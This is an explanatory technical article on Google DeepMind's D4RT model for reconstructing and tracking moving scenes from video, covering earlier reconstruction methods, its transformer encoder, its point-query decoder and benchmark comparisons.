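# D4RT: Google DeepMind's model for reconstructing moving scenes from video

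## What 4D reconstruction is and how it was done before D4RT

D4RT, short for Dynamic 4D Reconstruction and Tracking, is a neural network from Google DeepMind. It takes one ordinary video and gives the 3D position of any point seen in it, at any moment of the video. 4D reconstruction means recovering the shape of a scene and how it changes over time, which is the fourth dimension.

Zhang, Le Moing and colleagues (2025) published the model on 9 December 2025 in the paper *Efficiently Reconstructing Dynamic Scenes One D4RT at a Time*. On 22 January 2026, Le Moing and Sajjadi (2026) introduced it to a wider public in *D4RT*, on Google DeepMind's website. On 5 June, CVPR (2026), the leading annual conference on computer vision, gave the paper its Best Paper award. The conference received 16,092 submissions and accepted 4,089.

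A year earlier, CVPR (2025) gave the same prize to VGGT, a network from Oxford and Meta that reconstructs scenes from sets of images. D4RT's largest component takes its layout from VGGT. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Visual Geometry Group researchers awarded Best Paper at CVPR 2026* (2026) lists four of D4RT's fourteen authors as current or former members of the group VGGT came from. One of the four, Andrew Zisserman, credits the win to "a simpler model for these tasks than prior work", along with plenty of computing power and a strong team.

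### Why flat images make this hard

A camera throws depth away. Put the origin at the camera, with the $Z$ axis pointing along its line of sight. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ then lands in the image at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, and $x$ and $y$ count pixels from the centre of the image. Double $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together and the picture stays the same. A single pixel fixes a direction and leaves the distance open.

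A second view from a different place can settle the distance, because near things shift more than far things when the camera moves sideways. Classical 3D reconstruction relies on this effect, called parallax, which works as long as only the camera moves. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels slides 10 centimetres to the right between two frames. A lamp post 2 metres away shifts 50 pixels to the left in the image. So does a pedestrian 10 metres away who steps 40 centimetres to the left in the same interval, so the shift alone can't distinguish the two. Separating camera motion from object motion takes either more frames or some knowledge of how such objects usually move. Le Moing and Sajjadi add that objects pass behind one another or leave the frame, and a good reconstruction has to keep track of them anyway.

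Parallax cannot determine a scene's absolute size. A video of a street is identical to a video of a perfect scale model of that street if the camera's path is shrunk by the same factor. Many methods therefore recover a scene only up to an unknown overall scale. When researchers test these methods, they often first rotate, shift and rescale the predicted points to fit the true ones, a step called Sim(3) alignment.

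A depth map gives, for each pixel of a frame, the distance of the visible surface along the camera's viewing axis (the $Z$ above). The intrinsics are the camera's internal parameters, mainly its focal length. Depth and intrinsics together are enough to convert a pixel into a 3D point, since $X = xZ/f$ and $Y = yZ/f$, but only in the coordinates of the camera that took that frame. The extrinsics, or camera pose, are the camera's position and orientation at a given frame, and they are used to convert the points from every frame into one shared coordinate system. The result is a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions, one for each observed pixel. A track is the path of one physical point through 3D space over the frames of a video.

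A method can have perfect depth maps, intrinsics and extrinsics for a video and still lack tracks. For a video of a swan crossing a pond, they would give a perfect point cloud, but nothing in it would link the tip of the beak in frame 1 to the tip of the beak in frame 30. If the method pooled the points from all frames, the swan would appear several times, once for each place it had been, an error called ghosting.

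Ghosting was still a problem in 2026. *M^3* (2026), a system that maps a scene from a moving camera, turns pedestrians into blurry ghosts unless it first uses a motion map to identify and suppress them. *Static Scene Reconstruction from Dynamic Egocentric Videos* (2026) reports severe ghosting around hands and the objects they handle when MapAnything, a general-purpose reconstruction network, processes first-person video. Blacking out the moving pixels removed some of the ghosting but often left holes in the rest of the scene, so the paper's method instead limits the influence of those pixels inside the network. Both systems reduce ghosting by leaving out moving objects, which works for mapping a kitchen but not for tracking a hand moving through it.

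### Transformers in brief

D4RT and most of the recent systems below are built on transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that each represent a small piece of the input, such as a square of a photograph or, in D4RT, a small block of video. In its main operation, attention, the network scores how relevant every other token is to a given token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the other tokens' contents into the given token. A token for a car wheel in frame 3 can then draw on the tokens for the same wheel in frame 9. The network learns from examples how to score relevance.

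In self-attention, the tokens of one set draw information from each other. In cross-attention, they draw it from a different set. D4RT uses self-attention to encode the video and cross-attention to look up answers in the encoded video.

Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows faster than the length of the input. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports times of 0.14 seconds for 10 images and 3.12 seconds for 100 on one H100 graphics processor, an increase of about 22 times.

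A network of this kind can be feedforward, which means that once trained, it can process a new video without the per-video optimisation that the older methods needed.

### Solving each video from scratch

Structure from motion is the classical method. The software finds distinctive spots such as corners in each image, matches them across images and discards matches that disagree with the rest. From the surviving matches it estimates the camera poses and a sparse set of 3D points. Then it polishes everything at once in a step called bundle adjustment, which searches for the cameras and points that minimise

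$$\sum_{i,j} \left\| \mathbf{x}_{ij} - \pi\big(K(R_i \mathbf{P}_j + \mathbf{t}_i)\big) \right\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ is where the software found point $j$ in image $i$, $K$ contains the intrinsics, $R_i$ and $\mathbf{t}_i$ are the extrinsics of image $i$, and $\pi$ is the division by depth from the earlier formula. The sum measures how far the projections of the reconstructed points are from where the software found them in the images.

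Only the cameras are indexed by image $i$, so each point $\mathbf{P}_j$ has one position for the whole video. This assumes the scene is still, and no single value of $\mathbf{P}_j$ fits a point on a walking person. The solver can discard such points as errors, which works when there are few of them. When they fill much of the frame, they distort the camera estimates.

COLMAP, the most popular software of this kind, can fail on still scenes too. *DUSt3R* (Wang, Leroy and colleagues, 2023) lists some common causes: too few views, shiny surfaces and a camera that hardly moves. It also criticizes the design because each stage passes its errors on to the next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the classical methods enforce geometric consistency explicitly and produce reconstructions with a clear mathematical interpretation. The networks that followed mostly lack these advantages.

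*MegaSaM* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), also largely from Google DeepMind, kept bundle adjustment but redesigned the rest of the system for casual phone-style video, where people move about and the photographer may only turn on the spot. It builds on an existing design in which a network predicts how pixels move between frames and a bundle-adjustment layer uses those predictions to estimate camera parameters and depths. Another network predicts which pixels probably belong to moving objects, so that bundle adjustment can give them less weight.

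MegaSaM also gets its initial depth estimates from other networks. The original design began with the same depth at every pixel, but Li and colleagues found that this failed when the camera moved little and the scene moved a lot. They instead start with DepthAnything, which estimates relative depth from a single image, and use a second network, UniDepth, to supply the missing scale and a first estimate of the focal length. MegaSaM then adjusts cameras and depths over a sliding window of selected frames, then over the whole video.

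MegaSaM estimates how well the video constrains each unknown and uses this to set how much the final adjustment relies on single-image depth. With plenty of parallax, the video is enough to determine the geometry, and errors in the single-image depth only make the camera estimates worse. But if the camera only rotates, there is no parallax, and adjustment without the single-image depth can produce meaningless results.

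This made MegaSaM a strong system for estimating camera paths and depth, and it later became one of the main systems D4RT was compared with. Zhang and colleagues criticise it as a "complex mosaic" of separate models, whose outputs have to be made consistent through a compute-heavy optimisation that is run anew for every video. A more basic limitation is that MegaSaM estimates the depth of moving objects in each frame but doesn't match their points from one frame to the next, so they leave duplicate copies, or ghosts, in the pooled point cloud.

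### Feedforward networks that lose the moving points

DUSt3R, released in December 2023, dropped most of the classical pipeline. It takes two photographs, with no information about the cameras, and produces a point map for each, which assigns a 3D point to every pixel. Both maps use the coordinates of the first camera. One encoder turns each photograph into tokens. Two decoders, one for each image, then alternate between self-attention within their own image and cross-attention to the other, so each map draws on both images. Focal length and relative camera pose can then be computed from the maps with a short calculation.

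The network learns what it needs from training examples, including how to use visual cues such as shading and texture. Its architecture does not enforce the rules of perspective. For more than two images, Wang and colleagues run the network on many pairs and then fit the resulting maps together in a separate optimisation, so these larger jobs are not purely feedforward.

DUSt3R also finds matching pixels, treating two pixels as the same spot if their 3D points are nearest neighbours. This can fail when something in the scene moves. If the swan has swum half a metre between the photographs, the nearest neighbour of its beak may be its neck, or water. *St4RTrack* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that reconstruction and matching are two sides of one task only when the scene is still. It shows that MonST3R, a successor to DUSt3R trained on moving scenes, still has this problem. MonST3R correctly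 places the contents of each frame where they were at that moment, but doesn't match them to the same contents at other moments.

VGGT, a model from March 2025 with about 1.2 billion parameters, removed the restriction to pairs of images and can process up to hundreds in one pass. Its layers alternate between attention within each frame and attention across all frames. Separate output modules (heads) produce camera parameters, depth maps, point maps and features for tracking. The point maps are deliberately redundant, since the points can be computed from the depth maps and camera parameters. Training on all the outputs together still improved accuracy, and the points computed from depth and camera outputs were more accurate than those from the head trained to predict points directly.

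In a table of capabilities, Zhang and colleagues mark VGGT as unable to match points on moving objects. This is slightly harsh, because VGGT does have a tracking head, but it follows points only in the 2D image, not in 3D space. Wang and colleagues write that they did not design VGGT for dynamic scenes and that it handles small deformations but fails on large ones. To follow moving points, they added its features to CoTracker2, a specialised 2D tracker, and trained the combination further. This raised the share of visible points placed accurately on one benchmark from 78.9% to 84.0%. VGGT's features therefore contained useful information about motion, but the released model did not produce 3D tracks of moving objects.

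Like many of its predecessors, VGGT also expresses all its geometry in the coordinates of the first image, so a poor choice of first image can spoil the result. *$\pi^3$* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) removed this dependence in July 2025. For every frame, π3 outputs a camera pose and a point map in that frame's own coordinates, with one unknown scale common to all frames. Nothing in the model marks a frame's place in the sequence, so reordering the input frames only reorders the outputs. In a test on a standard set of scanned objects, with each image of a scene placed first in turn, the standard deviation of π3's average reconstruction error was 0.003, compared with 0.033 for VGGT.

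π3 accepts videos with moving objects and often does well on them. On Sintel, a benchmark made from an animated film, it cut VGGT's error in the camera path from 0.167 to 0.074. Yet its indifference to order has an odd consequence for video: the network has no information about which frame came before which, beyond what the pictures themselves give away. Its output contains poses and points for each frame and, once again, no thread that ties a moving point in one frame to the same point in another.

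### Trackers that follow the moving points

Point trackers instead start from a chosen pixel and follow it through the video. Early trackers followed it only in the flat image, while later ones used estimated depth to convert its path to 3D.

*SpatialTrackerV2* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) is the most capable of these. It treats a point's apparent 3D motion as the combined result of scene depth, camera motion and the object's own motion, and estimates all three in one trainable system. A front end predicts depth and rough camera poses, then uses them to compute initial tracks as if nothing in the scene moved. A back end corrects these tracks in repeated passes. Each pass updates a point's path in the image and in space, as well as the probabilities that the point is visible and that it is moving. Between passes, bundle adjustment refines the camera poses using the points that appear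 static, and the next pass uses the refined poses.

The design let Xiao and colleagues train on 17 datasets, including videos without recorded 3D tracks, because depth, poses and tracks have to agree with each other and any one of them can be used to check the others. Their system matched the accuracy of the leading optimisation-based methods at about 50 times the speed. They call it feedforward, while Zhang and colleagues describe it as reliant on "costly iterative refinement". Both descriptions are accurate, because SpatialTrackerV2 doesn't have to be retrained for a new video, but it does contain a loop that includes a small optimisation of the camera poses.

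Its other weakness is that it tracks points from only one frame, so anything hidden in that frame never gets a track. A reconstruction made from these tracks has a hole behind the swan.

St4RTrack, from April 2025, took DUSt3R's architecture and changed only the meaning of its output. Feng and colleagues noticed that a point map in a moving scene needs a label that earlier work had left out, namely the time. They write ${}^{a}\mathbf{X}^{b}_{t}$ for the 3D positions of the things seen in frame $b$, as they are at time $t$, in the coordinates of the camera at frame $a$. DUSt3R had no need of $t$, since nothing moved. MonST3R always set $t$ equal to $b$. For the first frame of a video and some later frame $j$, St4RTrack outputs

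$$ {}^{1}\mathbf{X}^{1}_{j} \quad\text{and}\quad {}^{1}\mathbf{X}^{j}_{j}. $$

The left-hand map shows where the contents of the first frame are at time $j$, which is tracking, and the right-hand map shows where the contents of frame $j$ are at that same time, which is reconstruction. Both maps use the first camera's coordinates, so they exclude camera motion. Pairing the first frame with every later frame gives tracks and geometry for the whole video in one coordinate system, at 30 frames a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

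The drawback is that the network can use only two frames at a time. If a cyclist is behind a van in frame 40, the frames just before would help a lot, but St4RTrack cannot use them. Feng and colleagues list occlusion, large camera movements and mismatched scale between pairs among the problems they did not fully solve, and suggest attention across many frames as a remedy. They also trained the model on small synthetic datasets, and it did better on real footage after extra training on the specific video, which took around five minutes on four data-centre processors. This extra training brings back some of the per-video work that feedforward methods were meant to remove.

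St4RTrack's notation comes close to describing D4RT. Its three labels give the frame a point comes from, the time of interest and the camera whose coordinates to use, and these are also three of the five numbers in a D4RT query. St4RTrack fixes most of them in advance and computes whole maps from two frames, whereas each D4RT query can set all three for a single point and looks up the answer in a representation of the entire clip.

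## How the encoder turns a video into a scene representation

D4RT's encoder, which has about 1 billion parameters, processes the whole clip once and outputs a set of vectors, the scene representation. A much smaller decoder then uses those vectors to answer queries about individual points. Zhang and colleagues designed the encoder to handle most of the difficult processing, which involves matching points across all the frames and capturing how the scene changes over time.

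### Cutting the clip into tokens

The input is a clip of 48 frames. D4RT resizes each frame to a square of 256 × 256 pixels, whatever its original shape, and cuts the clip into blocks 2 frames deep, 16 pixels high and 16 pixels wide. That makes

$$\frac{48}{2}\times\frac{256}{16}\times\frac{256}{16}=24\times 16\times 16=6{,}144$$

blocks. Each block contains 2 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 1,536 colour values, which a learned layer converts into one token. The encoder also adds a positional encoding, which marks where in the frame and when in the clip the block came from. π3 has no such marker for time.

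Resizing to a square distorts the picture. A widescreen 1920 × 1080 frame shrinks 7.5 times in width but only 4.2 times in height, so a round ball comes out tall and thin. The resized frame alone doesn't show whether the object was originally round. D4RT therefore turns the original ratio of width to height into one more token, for a total of 6,145.

It also loses detail. One token covers about 120 × 68 pixels of the widescreen original, an area that could contain a distant face. The decoder recovers some of the detail from a small patch of pixels attached to each query.

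### Attention within a frame and across the clip

The tokens then pass through a stack of self-attention layers. From each token $i$, a layer computes three vectors, $\mathbf{q}_i$, $\mathbf{k}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$, by multiplying the token by three learned matrices. It then computes

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\sum_{j\in S(i)} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\in S(i)}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

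where $d$ is the length of $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$. The layer uses the mixture $\mathbf{y}_i$ to update token $i$. $S(i)$ is the set of tokens that token $i$ can draw on.

D4RT alternates between two choices of $S(i)$, as VGGT does. In a frame-wise layer, a token draws only on tokens from its own frame. Since D4RT's blocks are two frames deep, a "frame" here must mean a pair of consecutive frames, with 256 tokens. In a global layer, every token draws on every other token in the clip. The diagram in Zhang and colleagues' appendix puts frame-wise attention first and shows a small network after each attention step that processes every token separately. Switching between the two kinds of attention takes almost no work. According to *VersaQ-3D* (2026), a paper on hardware for VGGT, the software only regroups the same array of tokens from many short sequences into one long one and back.

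Frames exchange information only in the global layers. These layers can link a token on a swan's beak at the start of the clip to the same beak two seconds later. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) examined these layers in VGGT and found that most of the attention weight falls on a small number of token pairs. The pattern resembles a table of matching points between images, which classical software would have computed explicitly but VGGT's global layers were not programmed to produce.

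The benefit of the frame-wise layers is less obvious, since a global layer already lets each token attend to every other token in its frame. Wang and colleagues say that alternating the two kinds of layer balances the exchange of information between images against normalising the tokens within each one. They trained versions of VGGT with equal numbers of parameters and measured the error of the reconstructed points on ETH3D, a set of photographed scenes with known geometry. The error was 0.709 with alternating layers, 0.827 with global layers only, and 1.061 with cross-attention from each frame to all the others. So restricting half of the layers to single frames reduced both the computation and the error. Zhang and colleagues adopted the scheme without publishing a similar comparison for D4RT, so the evidence for it comes from still scenes.

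The encoder is a 40-layer ViT-g, the "giant" size of the Vision Transformer, a standard design for applying transformers to images. The ordinary ViT-g in *VideoMAE V2* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also has 40 layers, with 1,408 numbers per token and 1,011 million parameters. D4RT's encoder has about the same number of parameters, which suggests that its 40 layers are 20 frame-wise and 20 global ones, since 40 of each would need about twice as many parameters.

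### Why global attention gets expensive

A global layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens, which is about 38 million pairs for 6,144 tokens. A frame-wise layer computes weights only within each of 24 groups of 256 tokens, for a total of 1.6 million pairs. Doubling the clip's length would double the frame-wise count and quadruple the global count.

The total arithmetic grows more slowly than this at first, because much of a transformer's computation doesn't involve pairs of tokens. In ViT-g, each layer has roughly 25 million parameters, and processing one token takes about one multiplication per parameter, however long the clip is. For a 48-frame clip, comparing that token with all the others in a global layer and mixing their contents takes another 2 × 6,144 × 1,408 multiplications, or about 17 million. The pairwise part is therefore about a quarter of the encoder's arithmetic. For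 a clip ten times as long, it would be more than three quarters, and the total would be about 33 times as large.

VGGT's measured running time also grows at a rate between linear and quadratic. Going from 100 to 200 images multiplied the time by 2.8, to 8.75 seconds, whereas linear growth would have multiplied it by 2 and quadratic growth by 4. Memory use almost doubled, from 21 to 41 gigabytes.

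Several groups have tried to reduce this computation in VGGT. *FlashVGGT* (2025) compares each token with a compressed set of tokens instead of with all of them. *BlazeVGGT* (2026) still updates the tokens of every frame, but it uses information from only a varied selection of frames to do so. VGGT-Ω, a May 2026 successor to VGGT by Wang and colleagues, replaces a quarter of the global layers with layers in which frames exchange information only through a few extra tokens each. D4RT keeps full global attention and limits each clip to 48 frames, so it has to process longer videos in pieces.

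### Encoding once and querying many times

The last layer's output is the scene representation, which Zhang and colleagues call the Global Scene Representation and write as

$$F=\mathcal{E}(V)\in\mathbb{R}^{N\times C},$$

where $V$ is the video, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder, $N$ the number of tokens and $C$ the length of each. It contains no explicit points, depths or camera positions. Nor is it much of a compression. If $F$ keeps the encoder's width of 1,408, it has about 8.7 million numbers, against 9.4 million colour values in the resized clip. What has changed is that each vector now combines information from the whole clip, where a block of pixels described only itself.

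The vectors in $F$ stay fixed once the encoder has produced them. Queries read the vectors without changing them, so the answer to one query cannot affect the answer to another, and the decoder can process any number of queries in parallel. The computationally intensive matching across frames happens only once, whether a user wants one point or a million. Training still adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce errors in the decoder's answers, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that the decoder can use.

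Bi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FastD4RT*, write the total cost as roughly

$$K\,C_{\mathcal{E}}+N_q\,C_{\mathcal{D}},$$

for a video cut into $K$ pieces and $N_q$ queries, where $C_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the cost of encoding one piece and $C_{\mathcal{D}}$ the cost of one query. They measured both parts on OpenD4RT, a community reproduction with public weights, because Google DeepMind has not released its own. When they tracked points in short videos, the encoder took most of the time. When they produced full depth maps, the decoder took almost all of it. A depth map for every frame of one clip needs 48 × 256 × 256 queries, about 3.1 million, so even a cheap query adds up.

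### The Scene Representation Transformer

The division into one encoding and many queries comes from an earlier Google model, usually called SRT, which was built for a different task. *Scene Representation Transformer* (Sajjadi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to show a place from new viewpoints, given a few photographs. Mehdi Sajjadi later led the D4RT project and proposed its SRT-style decoder.

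SRT first runs each photograph through a small convolutional network, which produces one vector for each 16 × 16 square of pixels. A transformer then updates each vector with information from the others, across all the photographs. The result is a set of vectors that together describe the scene, which the paper calls a set-latent scene representation. To draw a new view, the decoder takes one ray of light for each pixel, given by the camera's position $\mathbf{o}$ and the viewing direction $\mathbf{d}$. It uses cross-attention to look up the relevant vectors and outputs a colour. Training compares these colours with those in real or rendered images from the same viewpoint, so SRT needs no depth data or 3D points.

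Many earlier methods had to fit a network to each new scene or compress the scene into a single vector. SRT's set of vectors grows with the number of photographs, which gives it more capacity to represent complicated scenes. SRT encoded a new scene in about 0.01 seconds and then drew 121 images per second. Light Field Networks, an earlier model, drew 192 images per second but first needed about 100 seconds of optimisation for each new scene.

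D4RT keeps this structure, but its queries specify a pixel and three moments in the video instead of a ray, and the answers are 3D positions instead of colours. Its encoder processes blocks of video instead of the output of a convolutional network, and uses VGGT's alternating attention instead of SRT's purely global attention. SRT also tied every ray to the coordinates of one chosen photograph, whereas each D4RT query can specify its own reference camera.

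### Larger encoders

Zhang and colleagues trained D4RT with encoders of four sizes, from ViT-B with 90 million parameters to ViT-g with 1 billion, and tested them on Sintel. The depth error below is the average of $|\hat{z}-z|/z$, where $z$ is the true depth and $\hat{z}$ is the predicted depth, rescaled once for the whole video. ATE measures the error in the camera's position along its path, after Sim(3) alignment. The rotation error measures how far off the predicted camera rotation is between frames. Lower is better for all three metrics.

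| Encoder | Depth error | Camera position error (ATE) | Camera rotation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.319 | 0.145 | 0.266 |
| ViT-L | 0.256 | 0.073 | 0.191 |
| ViT-H | 0.226 | 0.070 | 0.186 |
| ViT-g | 0.191 | 0.078 | 0.160 |

Depth error fell with each increase in encoder size, by 40% in total. Camera position error halved between ViT-B and ViT-L and then stayed about the same, with ViT-g slightly worse than ViT-L. The camera test uses only 14 sequences and the paper gives one number per size, so a difference of 0.005 may be noise. For someone who only wanted the camera's path, an encoder several times smaller would apparently have been enough.

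Moving from ViT-H to ViT-g looks less worthwhile in a second version of the depth test, which also corrects for a constant shift. In that version, the error fell from 0.232 with ViT-B to 0.173 with ViT-H, but only to 0.168 with ViT-g. All four encoders started from pretrained weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a larger network from that of better pretraining.

### Starting from VideoMAE

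Pretraining made a bigger difference than size. D4RT's encoder starts from the weights of VideoMAE, a network trained on unlabelled video to fill in missing parts. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) cuts a clip into the same 2 × 16 × 16 blocks that D4RT uses and hides 90% to 95% of them. Its encoder processes only the visible blocks. A small decoder then predicts the pixels of the hidden blocks, and training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the real pixels. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, and the encoder can be used as the starting point for other tasks.

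If the hidden blocks are chosen carelessly, video makes this exercise too easy, because a block hidden in one frame is often visible, almost unchanged, in the next. Tong and colleagues therefore hide the same positions in every frame, which they call tube masking. The network can't fill in a still background by copying from a neighbouring frame, because the same part is hidden there too. But a moving object may pass through a visible gap, and the network then has to model some of its motion to fill in the rest. That seems close to what D4RT needs, though Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the pretraining helps.

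To measure the effect of pretraining, the researchers trained D4RT with the smaller ViT-L encoder twice, once from random weights and once from VideoMAE's. With random weights, the depth error on Sintel was 0.738, which means that predicted depths were off by almost three quarters of the true distance on average, so the model had barely learned the task. Starting from VideoMAE's weights reduced the depth error to 0.302, the camera position error from 0.334 to 0.091, and the rotation error from 1.126 to 0.245 degrees. More training might have narrowed the gap, but the paper did not test this. The 0.302 also differs from the 0.256 listed for ViT-L in the size comparison, so the two sets of runs must have used different settings and their results are not directly comparable.

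Tong and colleagues found a similar gap in a different task, recognising actions in short clips. Their network correctly classified 69.6% of clips in the Something-Something V2 dataset with VideoMAE pretraining and 32.6% without it.

For the pretrained weights, Zhang and colleagues cite VideoMAE V2, which extended the VideoMAE method to ViT-g and to 1.35 million unlabelled clips. Its ViT-g uses 14-pixel squares and D4RT uses 16-pixel squares, so D4RT's first layer cannot be an unchanged copy of the published one. The attention layers are easier to reuse because the size of their matrices does not depend on the number of tokens. Pretraining a ViT-g with the original VideoMAE method took more than two weeks on 64 A100 graphics processors, and version 2 cut the time by about a third. The roughly two days that Zhang and colleagues report for training D4RT do not include this pretraining.

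## How the decoder answers a query about one point

The decoder locates one point at a time. Besides the scene representation $F$, it takes a query of five numbers,

$$\mathbf{q}=(u,\,v,\,t_{\text{src}},\,t_{\text{tgt}},\,t_{\text{cam}}).$$

The first two give a position in the picture, with $u$ running from 0 to 1 across its width and $v$ from 0 to 1 along its height. The source frame $t_{\text{src}}$ is the frame in which to look up that position. The target time $t_{\text{tgt}}$ is the moment at which the user wants to know where the point is. The reference camera $t_{\text{cam}}$ is the frame whose camera defines the coordinates of the answer. From these numbers and $F$, the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ computes a 3D position:

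$$\mathbf{P}=\mathcal{D}(\mathbf{q},F)\in\mathbb{R}^3.$$

Each query specifies a pixel in a frame, a time and a camera. The decoder predicts where the point seen at that pixel is at that time, as measured from that camera. Le Moing and Sajjadi describe the whole model as centred on this one question.

Each of the three times can be set independently to any of the clip's 48 frames. A grid of 256 × 256 pixels therefore allows 65,536 × 48³ different queries, or about 7.2 billion. The decoder processes only the queries a user needs.

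### What each of the three times changes

Suppose someone walks towards a pond while filming a swan that swims to the right. In frame 10, a spot on the swan's breast is at the centre of the picture, 6 metres away. By frame 40, the walker has moved 1 metre forward without turning the camera, and the swan has swum half a metre. The queries below all use the centre of the picture ($u=v=0.5$). The answers give the distance to the right, the vertical distance and the distance forward, in metres.

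| Source frame | Target time | Reference camera | What the answer describes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | The breast in frame 10, from where the walker stood in frame 10 | (0, 0, 6) |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | The breast in frame 40, from where the walker stood in frame 10 | (0.5, 0, 6) |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | The breast in frame 10, from where the walker stood in frame 40 | (0, 0, 5) |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | A spot on the wing in frame 10, from where the walker stood in frame 10 | (−0.5, 0, 6) |

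We can isolate the swan's movement by changing only the target time, or the walker's by changing only the reference camera. A reed on the far bank stays still, so a new target time would leave its coordinates unchanged, but a new reference camera would still place it a metre closer.

Changing the source frame selects a different point. By frame 40 the breast has moved off centre, and the centre pixel shows a spot on the wing half a metre further back. The last query gives that spot's position 30 frames earlier, so queries can go backwards in time as well as forwards.

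The metres are only for illustration. D4RT's training ignores the overall scale of a scene, so its answers come in units of unknown size.

The decoder estimates a point's position even if the point is hidden at the target time, as when the swan is behind a post in frame 40. The point must be visible in the source frame, though, because a pixel can only identify the surface it shows. *Point4D* (2026), which describes a later system, lists this requirement as a drawback of starting from pixels instead of 3D positions.

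### Building the query token

The decoder is a transformer, so it first has to turn the query into a token. Zhang and colleagues do this by computing several vectors of equal length and adding them together. Xia, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *Gen4P*, a later model with the same kind of query, write out the calculation, which in simplified notation is

$$\mathbf{z}_0=\text{MLP}\big(\mathbf{f}_{\text{position}}+\mathbf{e}_{\text{source}}+\mathbf{e}_{\text{target}}+\mathbf{e}_{\text{camera}}+\mathbf{f}_{\text{patch}}\big),$$

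where $\mathbf{z}_0$ is the finished token and MLP is a small network of fully connected layers.

The first term, $\mathbf{f}_{\text{position}}$, encodes the position as Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of $u$ and $v$ at several frequencies. Neighbouring pixels in a 256-pixel-wide image differ in $u$ by only 0.004, which may barely change a network's output. But a sine wave with 64 cycles across the image can go from 0 to 1 between one pixel and the next. Slower waves encode the rough position, which the fast waves make exact.

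The three $\mathbf{e}$ terms encode the times. Each comes from its own learned table of 48 vectors, one per frame. If they shared a single table, source frame 10 with target time 40 would give the same token as source frame 40 with target time 10, because the order of terms in a sum makes no difference. The tables have no entry for a 49th frame or for a moment between two frames.

The remaining term, $\mathbf{f}_{\text{patch}}$, encodes a patch of 9 × 9 pixels centred on the point in the source frame. A small network converts the patch's 243 colour values into a vector. The encoder has already processed this information, but in blocks 16 pixels wide, and one block can contain both the edge of the swan's neck and the water behind it. The patch helps to identify which of the two the query is about.

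### Eight layers of cross-attention

The token then passes through eight cross-attention layers. Each uses the attention formula from the encoder, except that the token $\mathbf{z}$ supplies the vector $\mathbf{q}$ while the scene representation supplies the keys $\mathbf{k}_j$ and values $\mathbf{v}_j$. The layer adds the resulting mixture to the token, and a small network processes the sum before the next layer. Information from one layer can therefore change what the token matches in the next. However, Bi and colleagues found that the later layers rely on nearly the same scene tokens for every query.

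The decoder has 144 million parameters, about a seventh as many as the encoder. Since $F$ doesn't change between queries, software can compute the keys and values for all eight layers once per clip and reuse them, as Bi and colleagues do. Each layer still compares the query with all of the roughly 6,000 scene tokens, for a total of about 49,000 comparisons per query.

After the last layer, simple learned projections turn the token into 13 numbers. Three of them are the 3D position $\mathbf{P}$. The diagram in Zhang and colleagues' appendix lists the other ten:

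- the point's 2D position in the image (two numbers)
- whether the point is visible at the target time (one)
- its 3D motion between the source frame and the target time (three)
- the surface normal, which is the direction the surface faces (three)
- the model's confidence in its answer (one).

With target time 40 and reference camera 10, the correct motion is (0.5, 0, 0) for the swan's breast and zero for the reed. Some of these outputs overlap, since a 2D position can be calculated from a 3D position and the camera's intrinsics. Zhang and colleagues include them mainly as extra training signals, though the visibility output is also useful for tracking.

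### Why queries do not interact

The decoder has no self-attention, so it processes each query independently. This reduces the computation needed for training. Zhang and colleagues decode only 2,048 queries per clip at each training step, while a full set of depth maps takes 3.1 million. Networks that output whole frames need much more computation to learn from a few points. Wang and colleagues note in the VGGT-Ω paper that VGGT's output heads use a lot of memory because they keep several high-resolution feature maps.

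Training on scattered points may also have a drawback. Xia and colleagues argue that their model learns less about geometry this way than from pretraining on dense 3D data. When they added a component pretrained on dense depth maps, the depth error on Bonn, a set of indoor videos with moving people, fell from 0.074 to 0.059. On Sintel, the error barely changed, from 0.180 to 0.182.

Decoding each query independently also lets users choose any set of queries. During training, the queries in a batch are mostly unrelated points at random times. In use, they might be every pixel of one frame, or one point at 48 successive times. If queries could exchange information, the model might learn to depend on the random mixture used in training and do badly on a more regular set. Zhang and colleagues report "major performance drops" from allowing self-attention between queries in early experiments. They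 give no figures, so it's hard to judge how large the drops were or whether a different training mixture would have prevented them.

Other models do benefit from processing points together. The paper on CoTracker, a 2D tracker, is subtitled *It is better to track together*. *4RC* (2026), another 4D reconstruction model, alternates self-attention and cross-attention in its motion decoder. But that decoder processes the tokens of a whole frame and outputs the motion of every pixel, so its inputs have the same regular arrangement in training and in use. The drops that Zhang and colleagues saw may therefore be specific to training on random queries.

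Running many queries in parallel is also efficient, because the decoder's computation grows only in proportion to their number. With self-attention among queries, it would grow with the square of the number processed together. For 3.1 million queries at once, each layer would need about 500 times as many comparisons between queries as it now needs between queries and scene tokens. Because the queries are independent, software can split a large set into batches of any size without changing the answers. *UniQuery4R* (2026), a later model with a four-layer query decoder, supports up to 100,000 queries in one pass.

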